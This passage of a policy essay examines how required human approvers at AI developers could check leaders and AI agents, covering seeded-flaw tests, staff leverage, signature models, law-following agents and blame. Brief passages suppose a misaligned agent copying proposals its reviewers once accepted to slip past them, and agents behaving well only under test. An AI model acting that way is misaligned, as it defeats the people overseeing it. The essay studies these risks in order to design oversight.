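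Small sample sizes are a bigger problem for the most important decisions. A reviewer who reads twenty code changes a day will meet enough planted flaws to produce a reliable score, but a board that approves a dozen large runs and releases a year might see only four planted proposals. Catching all four would prove little, because a board that catches only 47% of flaws would do the same about 5% of the time. Regulators could pool results from several companies or run longer exercises outside the normal schedule, but the board would know that an exercise was not real. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the scores probably overstate how well reviewers do in everyday work.

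Tests with planted flaws also cover only the flaws that somebody has thought of, and a company that writes its own tests can make them easy. A misaligned agent could study which proposals its reviewers had accepted and write a similar one. Reviewers who passed the usual tests might still fail to catch it.

Many decisions also have no single correct answer, and for these the method of the analysts' experiment may work better than planting a flaw. A company could give two approvers the same evidence, along with briefings from agents that favor opposite options, assigned by coin flip. If the approvers keep reaching the same decision, they are probably judging for themselves. If each keeps following her own agent, neither is exercising independent judgment. Nobody has published such a test of approvers at an AI developer. Running one on medium-sized decisions would take little effort. The company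 would have to tell the approvers in general terms that their briefings might be slanted, which could make them more careful.

Seeding may also make it slightly easier to refuse an agent's proposal, because an approver who turns down one that her colleagues badly want can say that it looked like a test. This excuse would not help much once the chief executive had told her that the proposal was his own.

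## Whether required staff can refuse the company's leaders

If an approver rejects the chief executive's proposal, the refusal is effective only if the operation stays stopped. The chief executive may still be able to proceed by finding someone else to sign, replacing the approver with a more agreeable colleague or having an engineer bypass the check.

On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next official, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. Nixon needed only one willing official and could keep going down the line until he found one. The refusals still hurt him, because the public outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor within weeks. An approver who refuses in private at an AI company causes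 no such outcry, and a secretly altered model could be in use before anyone heard about it.

### What gave staff leverage at OpenAI and Google

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. By Monday morning, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought him back, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the end of that day.

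The threat was credible because the employees would have lost little by leaving. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted to follow Altman, and other companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. Their departure would have left OpenAI with almost no one who knew how to build its models. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, changed sides under pressure from staff. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

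OpenAI's employees probably showed more power than staff at any other AI company have when they restored their chief executive over the objections of the board that supervised him. They may have been right about the board, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been planning a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Staff who admire a leader or own a lot of stock may have great leverage and use it to support him.

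Google staff used their leverage against management over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google took on part of the program in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a petition against it, and on June 1, 2018, Google's cloud chief told staff that the company would not renew the contract, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). The petition warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", and about a dozen people resigned, according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*.

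The signers were only about 5% of Google's full-time staff, so their numbers alone do not explain the result. The contract was also small, worth between $9 million and $15 million at the time, though executives hoped it would grow to $250 million. Google let it expire rather than cancel it.

A smaller protest at Google is closer to what a required approver would face. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature for sensitive military work. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that management postponed the feature, or at least reduced its scope. The feature was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have assigned it to other engineers. The nine had influence because their colleagues treated them as heroes and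 their refusal helped start the larger protests.

Eight years later the same methods failed. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful" purpose. Around 1,000 people signed an open letter against the deal, but Google kept it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several explanations from current and former employees. Layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and managers thought AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organize. Google could also point to several competitors that had accepted similar terms.

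Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that an engineer, Sofia Liguori, left in October. She said colleagues were afraid to speak, while Google said it had strict policies against retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Their resignations did not reverse the deal. A required approver's resignation could even backfire, because the company could then replace her with someone more willing.

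Some DeepMind staff in London want a formal right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, and organizers say in Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that they want the union's agreement to include it. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a UK government body to trigger a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind's position is that the union can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Employees told Steinhorn they need to organize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

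### What a crew of twenty would keep

Twenty required approvers would be about 0.4% of Anthropic's staff, so they would not have the numbers that OpenAI's employees had. Their skills may not stay scarce either. Brookings' *Researchers United* cites a venture capitalist who relayed an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Agents are steadily taking over that work, and someone who reviews proposals may be easier to replace than someone who can invent a better training method.

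A law can create the remaining source of leverage by making it disruptive to lose an approver. Suppose no large run may start while an approver's post is vacant, and only a regulator can certify a replacement. Dismissing even an approver with fairly ordinary skills would then delay new large runs until the regulator certified a successor. If the company could promote somebody the same afternoon, dismissing her would cause almost no delay. Any exception that lets runs start while an approver is sick should not apply to a vacancy the company created.

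The approvers would also need a way to tell others that they had refused. Google's nine engineers would have had much less influence if nobody outside their team had known about their refusal.

### How many signatures a leader can find

A simple model shows how much depends on who picks the signers. Suppose a leader wants approval for an abuse, such as secretly training the next model to obey him. He needs *k* signatures from a pool of *n* people. Each would sign with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the leader can find out who is willing without any risk to himself. If he may choose the signers, he succeeds whenever the pool contains at least *k* willing people:

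P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *qⁱ* (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

If someone else assigned the *k* signers before the leader asked, all of them must be willing, which has probability *qᵏ*. For a pool of 20, his chances are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Leader chooses, *q* = 0.2 | Assigned in advance, *q* = 0.2 | Leader chooses, *q* = 0.5 | Assigned in advance, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
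| 2 | 93% | 4% | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 37% | 0.03% | 99% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.00001% | 59% | 0.1% |

When *q* is 0.2, four out of five people would refuse, but a leader who can choose his signers still gets two signatures 93% of the time. Assigning two signers in advance protects the company better than requiring five whom the leader can choose. If selective hiring raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.5, the leader's chance of finding ten signers rises from 0.3% to 59%. The Brookings article mentions an urge at some AI labs to hire only "true believers", which could raise *q* even if nobody intended it.

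Assignment helps only if a refusal is final. If the leader can resubmit his request to newly drawn pairs of signers until one pair agrees, his chance rises back to 93%, because he needs only two willing people in the pool. If he can also fire those who refuse and hire replacements, he will eventually get approval, after trying an average of five people per post.

The more signatures a rule requires, the fewer people it takes to block legitimate work, as with the key holders for model weights. When the signers are assigned, one refusal blocks the work. If each signer refused 5% of good proposals, two assigned signers would both approve a good proposal about 90% of the time, but ten would all approve it only about 60% of the time.

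It might be better to draw five approvers by lot and require four of them to agree. With the same assumptions and *q* at 0.2, this would let through 0.7% of abuses and 98% of good proposals, and no single approver could block a proposal. But if selective hiring raised *q* to 0.5, 19% of abuses would get through, so drawing lots does not make up for a badly chosen pool.

### When asking is risky and approvers influence each other

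The model overstates the leader's chance of success in one respect, because it leaves out the fact that everyone who refuses him becomes a witness. If he asked people one at a time, he would get about eight refusals on average while seeking two signatures. If each person who refused had a 10% chance of reporting him to someone who could stop him, his chance of success would fall from 93% to about 50%. At 30%, it would be about 21%. A safe and fast way to report such a request may therefore be a better safeguard than requiring several more signatures.

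The assumption that people decide independently is more doubtful. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, discusses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in an AXRP podcast interview (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). Singh argues that soldiers go along with a coup mainly because they expect other soldiers to do so. A plotter may gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone has already agreed and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the silence as proof that the others have agreed.

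A chief executive could do much the same by showing each approver her colleagues' signatures. He could also tell all of them the same convincing story, perhaps that a rival is about to release something dangerous. If he had such a story one time in ten, his chance of getting ten signatures would be about 10% rather than 0.3%, and even requiring all 20 would not lower it much.

Refusal can also spread. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 65% of volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what appeared to be the strongest available electric shock. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 10% of volunteers gave the strongest shock. Later researchers have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, but the difference between the two groups is very large. It would make sense to collect approvals separately, so that a leader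 cannot use some people's approvals to pressure others, and to show every refusal to the whole pool immediately.

### Who chooses the approvers and who can remove them

Other industries have tried various ways to keep people in important posts independent of the organizations that pay them.

| Post | Who chooses the person | What protects her position | Effect of her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator | The plant's owner, from people the NRC has licensed | A ban on retaliation over safety concerns | She can shut the reactor down |
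| EU data protection officer | Her employer | A ban on dismissal for doing the job | None automatically, since she only advises |
| Ship's master | The shipowner, from certified officers | Mostly her contract and national law | Final on safety at sea |
| Director of an EU bank | The owners or the board, but the regulator can object | Little | Depends on the bank's own rules |
| Auditor of a US listed company | Independent directors, since 2002 | The company must disclose a change of auditor | The company gets no clean audit opinion |

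An approver meant to restrain the chief executive would need to be chosen by someone outside the company, have a secure job, and be able to stop the operation by refusing, but none of these posts meets all three conditions.

US nuclear workers have had strong legal protection for decades. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting safety violations or for refusing, after explaining why, to break nuclear safety law. A worker who wins a case can get their job back with lost pay. But the law was slow to help George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s, he found that the company was moving used fuel in ways its license did not allow. He spent about two years pressing the company before he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and he said that managers and colleagues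 turned against him. In 1996, after *Time* had put his story on its cover, the NRC ordered the company to let an independent third party oversee how it handled employees' concerns.

Europe's data protection officers, who oversee how organizations use personal data, have better job security. Employers may not tell them how to do their job or dismiss them for doing it. German law goes further and generally allows dismissal only for serious cause. When the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018 during a reorganization, German courts found the dismissal invalid, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that EU law allows this extra protection. However, an officer can only object, and the company can go ahead anyway. An AI approver would need both this job security and a rule that the operation cannot proceed without their signature.

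Captains have legal authority to refuse unsafe orders, but they can still face trouble for using it. The SOLAS treaty forbids anyone, including the shipowner, to prevent a ship's master from taking a decision she considers necessary for safety at sea. Aviation law makes the captain the final authority on a flight. In August 2008, during the war in Georgia, the captain of a Polish government aircraft refused to fly the president, Lech Kaczyński, into Tbilisi and landed in Azerbaijan instead. The president was angry, and one politician asked prosecutors to investigate, though the captain later received a medal. In April 2010 the copilot from that flight was in command when the president's aircraft crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board. Russian investigators blamed pressure on the crew, while the Polish inquiry found no direct pressure. Nobody can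 know what the captain at Smolensk was thinking, but even a successful refusal may teach colleagues to expect trouble if they refuse.

EU banking law comes closest to a staffing mandate for senior management. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, regulators may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. They must also refuse the license if the people in charge lack the necessary reputation, knowledge or experience. An AI law could copy this almost word for word, so that a second vetted person would know what the chief executive was doing.

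But the rule does not require both directors to sign each decision, and the owners usually choose both of them. European law has had a version of the rule since 1977, but that did not prevent the fraud at BCCI, a bank registered in Luxembourg and run largely from London, which regulators closed in 1991. Two directors with the same loyalties are closer to the signers a leader chooses in the model than to a pair assigned by someone else.

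The rules could also require a signature from an outside evaluator, and the White House Accord already provides for an external auditor. But a company that pays its evaluators can put pressure on them, as happened in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, which it audited. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its work for the company. Enron collapsed in December 2001. A US law passed the next year had independent directors choose the auditor and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

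The best evidence for assigning auditors from outside comes from a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone contributed.

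An AI regulator could adopt all of these measures by charging developers a fee, drawing evaluators by lot from an approved pool and checking a sample of their work. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A small pool is also easier for a company to influence. Outside selection still seems the most valuable of these measures, because it also makes it harder for a leader to fill the pool with people who will always agree with him.

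### Whether approvers would have too much power

One problem with giving approvers this much independence is that nobody elected them and shareholders could not easily remove them. A few people with unusual views could delay a valuable medical model, or threaten to withhold approval unless they got a raise. Staff can also use their leverage to weaken oversight, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

An approver can block a training run or a model release but cannot start one herself, and her refusal usually leaves the company with the model it already has. This limits the harm she can do, though less so when delay is dangerous, for example when a release would fix a serious security hole. Restricting her power to a short list of reserved decisions would help, as would fixed terms, written reasons and a ban on negotiating her own pay while a decision is pending.

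A mandate also needs a way to overrule a bad refusal. In the British government, the most senior official in each department must object if a minister proposes spending that appears improper or wasteful. The minister can still go ahead by giving a written direction, which the department normally publishes. In June 2015 an official objected to a £3 million grant for a charity called Kids Company. Ministers had to put their names to a written direction to make the payment, and the charity closed weeks after they did so.

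This works well for disagreements about judgment, because a leader who is confident in a model can openly overrule a nervous approver. It would not stop a leader who is willing to take the blame, or who expects that soon nobody will be able to hold them accountable. For decisions that could give one person secret control over a model, the power to overrule should belong to someone the chief executive did not choose, such as a regulator or an outside panel. That body would need its own protection from political pressure, and no design avoids this problem completely.

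### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Another objection is that AI agents might check leaders better than people can. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code, but today's models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. The paper therefore proposes that agents follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

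Such agents would have advantages over human approvers. They would take part in the thousands of small steps that no person reviews, add almost no delay, and have no stock or careers to worry about. Forethought proposes a related rule that AI systems doing research should refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security. If this rule worked reliably, human signatures would add much less protection against a rogue chief executive.

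The company trains the agents, so a leader who can't persuade them to break the law may be able to retrain them or use an earlier version without the same restrictions. Human approvers outside the leader's control are most useful here if they must sign off on changes to the training objective, including any that would remove the agents' restrictions.

The agents also would not refuse independently. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are mostly copies of a few models, so in the signature model they are closer to two or three signers than to 30,000. If the leader's wording persuades one agent to comply, it will probably persuade the rest. Twenty people with different backgrounds would be harder to persuade all at once, although a convincing story or a shared fear of dismissal could still sway many of them.

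Another weakness of law-following agents is that leaders can abuse power legally. Davidson points out that current law might allow a government to program military robots simply to follow the head of state's orders. A law-following agent could also help with a reckless release that no statute forbids. A human approver could refuse a plan because it seemed wrong or unwise, provided the mandate let her refuse legal plans and protected her when she did.

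Punishment also works differently on people. Human employees have their own duty to obey the law, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) stresses that this duty traditionally exists to stop employers from profiting by passing harm on to others. An approver who signs off on a crime can go to prison. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains that threats may not deter AI agents, because their motives may differ greatly from ours and people may be unable to switch them off. It suggests designing agents that accept the law as a reason to act, even when nobody would punish them for breaking it. Such agents would be very valuable, but a company would have to show that its agents had this disposition and were not just behaving well during tests, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

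None of this justifies training agents to obey illegal orders. A leader who faced both required staff and agents that refuse such orders would first have to get approval to remove the agents' limits, and the people he asked would have good reason to wonder why he wanted to.

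## Who is blamed when a required human approves something harmful

If a proposal turns out badly, the person who approved it is an obvious one to blame, because she could have refused. Sometimes that will be fair. But a company can also make someone the official approver without giving her the time or information she would need to decide differently. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what may then happen to her. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation at the expense of her own.

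### Two accidents and what the concept claims

Elish's first case is Three Mile Island, the accident that led to the NRC's staffing rules. The crew cut back the cooling water partly because the control room had no direct indicator of its level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticized the plant's management and design, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

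The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

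Elish traces part of this to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Elish argues that the public, and sometimes official investigators, focus on the person closest to the accident and pay too little attention to designers, managers and regulators. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the Air France pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. She is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

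She also describes an exception, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months on the causes. An approver at an AI company could still be blamed, because reporters would probably learn the approver's name before anyone had worked out what the agents did.

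### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber expected her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

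Two people had shared this work until the autumn of 2017. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had started training for the passenger-seat job and switched to working alone that October. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had removed a second chance to spot danger and given the remaining operator more to do, including a task that took her eyes off the road.

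The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking because the two systems' radars might interfere.

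Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

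The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* adds that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

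In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors consultant Marc Green calls the NTSB's ranking inexplicable. He points out that Vasquez had already completed the test route 72 times and argues that she was bound to lose vigilance. The NTSB itself found that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures. But streaming a show goes well beyond a lapse in attention. The NTSB's "probable cause" is also not a legal verdict, since the agency does not assign fault, and the law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

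The legal outcomes were more lopsided than the NTSB's findings. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, which avoided a court precedent on liability, as Fortune (2018) noted. A year later, Sheila Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a short letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

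Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's figure of two to four seconds suggests that the operator had a real chance, so she was not purely a moral crumple zone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, turned Volvo's braking back on and installed a system that alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away. It was unfair that only the operator was convicted over the crash, because managers had left her alone in the car and could have made most of these changes earlier.

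### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Experiments suggest that the public response to the crash reflects a general pattern. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018 preprint; final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, people blamed the human more than the machine.

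In one study, a machine that was driving received an average blame score of 68 out of 100 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human. In another, a car with no human driver scored 76, and the same machine scored 60 when it had a human backup. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

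People may blame a human for harm even when they know she had little chance of preventing it. In Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver although they recognized that automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash. Even passengers in fully automated cars get some blame, partly because others expect them to have foreseen the harm, according to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026).

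An approver's work is more like a bank employee's than a driver's. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants rated a human employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that employee. This was apparently because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, so the effect could weaken as agents become more independent. The studies were not preregistered, and other research has found that people are quick to blame algorithms. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence may also judge differently from people who read a short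 story.

An approver may feel less responsible than others think she is. In an experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and chose how to handle emergencies. An AI system left them with six, four, two or one possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Those with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, including those with only two. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection did nothing to save the drone. A company that lets an approver choose between two versions of a release may therefore make her feel responsible without giving her a real chance to prevent harm.

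### The person who signs the deployment decision

Suppose AI agents test a new model, misread one test, choose which results to include in the file and recommend releasing the model. The approver spends a day on the file, misses the mistake and signs, and criminals later use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. This resembles Awad's backup cases, in which the machine makes the first mistake and a human fails to correct it. The approver would probably be blamed more than the agents. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of its maker, so the experiment also suggests that the company would be blamed less than if its agents had released the model by themselves.

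A staffing mandate could shield a company by ensuring there is always a human to blame. The protection would be greatest in public opinion and perhaps in criminal cases, where prosecutors find it easier to charge a person who broke a rule than a company that designed a job badly. It would be weaker in civil cases, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. But a company could still cite the required human approvals as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

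Making the approver personally liable would give her a reason to read the file, but could also distort her decisions. Say a release would bring society $100 million in benefits if it goes well and cause $1 billion in harm if it goes badly. The release is worth making if the chance of harm is below about 9%. An approver who would earn a $20,000 bonus from a good release and lose $2 million from a bad one would have a personal incentive to refuse whenever the chance is above 1%, so she would block many releases that are worth making. If she also owned $44 million of the company's shares, the average holding at Anthropic, and a good release would raise their value by 1%, she would gain $460,000 and could accept a risk of up to about 19%. She might then approve releases that are too risky for society, despite facing the same penalty.

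There is some evidence from medicine that liability makes people too cautious. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found that state laws limiting doctors' liability cut hospital spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order care of little value. For a human approver at an AI developer, the equivalent would be to demand another round of tests every time.

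Recruitment could be harder still. Few people can judge a frontier model, and most of them could earn as much in a job without the legal risk. A company could promise to pay any fine, but that would remove much of the incentive to be careful. The people most willing to accept the risk might also understand it least.

### Keeping liability with the company and matching duties to control

The simplest remedy is for the law to state that a human signature does not reduce the company's liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, already makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under such a rule, the company gains nothing in court by blaming its approver and has a reason to give her enough time to review. For cars, Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that government safety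 rules may work better than lawsuits, because juries may blame the machine too little. Company liability also has limits, since a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, and a chief executive intent on abuse may not care what shareholders pay.

An approver's duties should match what she controls. She could be held responsible for reading the required documents, reporting her doubts and not signing for a colleague. The executive who set the deadline, chose the number of reviewers or decided which logs they could see should be held responsible for those choices. In the Uber case, Vasquez would have been responsible for having watched her phone, and someone else would have been responsible for removing her partner and failing to review the recordings. But control is often shared. An executive can say she approved the deadline because the agents described the risks as low in their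 summary.

A right to refuse on the record helps settle disputes over blame. If an approver refuses and someone with the authority to overrule her does so, responsibility passes to that person, as it does when a British minister issues a written direction. The record should also include requests for more time, data or staff, because an approver who asked for another week and did not get it is less culpable than one who never asked. Protection from dismissal also matters, since few people will create evidence against a boss who can fire them. A company may discourage written objections because they could be used against it, so a regulator should hold a copy of the record that the company cannot edit. The record can also hurt an approver who writes down serious doubts and then signs, because her note becomes the best evidence against her.

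### The UK Senior Managers regime

Britain has tried to hold the people who control resources responsible through its Senior Managers regime. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators fined only one executive of the failed bank HBOS, Peter Cummings, who ran its corporate lending. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

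Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts. She has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the bank must show that its managers' statements together cover every important area. When the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalize her if they prove that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016 before it took effect. Firms may not pay a manager's fine or insure her against it.

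The closest case to that of an AI approver involves TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check the IT supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who accepts an AI agent's statement that a model is safe would be in a similar position. Abarca had far more power than a junior reviewer to demand better evidence, which makes his penalty easier to defend. However, regulators announced no fine for the chief executive, so even this regime does not always penalize the most senior person.

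Evidence that the regime has changed behavior comes mostly from the firms. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of those surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual conduct. But they were answering their own regulator, and nobody can observe how the same banks would have behaved without the regime. Critics point to the small number of fines, which could mean either that managers now take more care or that cases are too hard to prove. Firms complain that approvals are slow and that managers spend their time compiling evidence of "reasonable steps". In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms.

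An AI law could easily borrow the map of responsibilities. One named executive would be responsible for having enough reviewers, another for monitoring agents and another for access to the model weights. If the first executive cut the review team from 24 to six while the number of proposals doubled, she would have to explain why that was reasonable, even if every release carried the required signatures. The law would thus hold executives accountable for the kind of decision that nobody at Uber answered for in court.

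It would be less effective against a chief executive who abuses his position on purpose. In 2018 UK regulators fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague he had hired. A fine of that size would do little to deter the founder of a leading AI company. Regulators can also force a senior manager out of the job by withdrawing their approval, but they let Staley stay in his.
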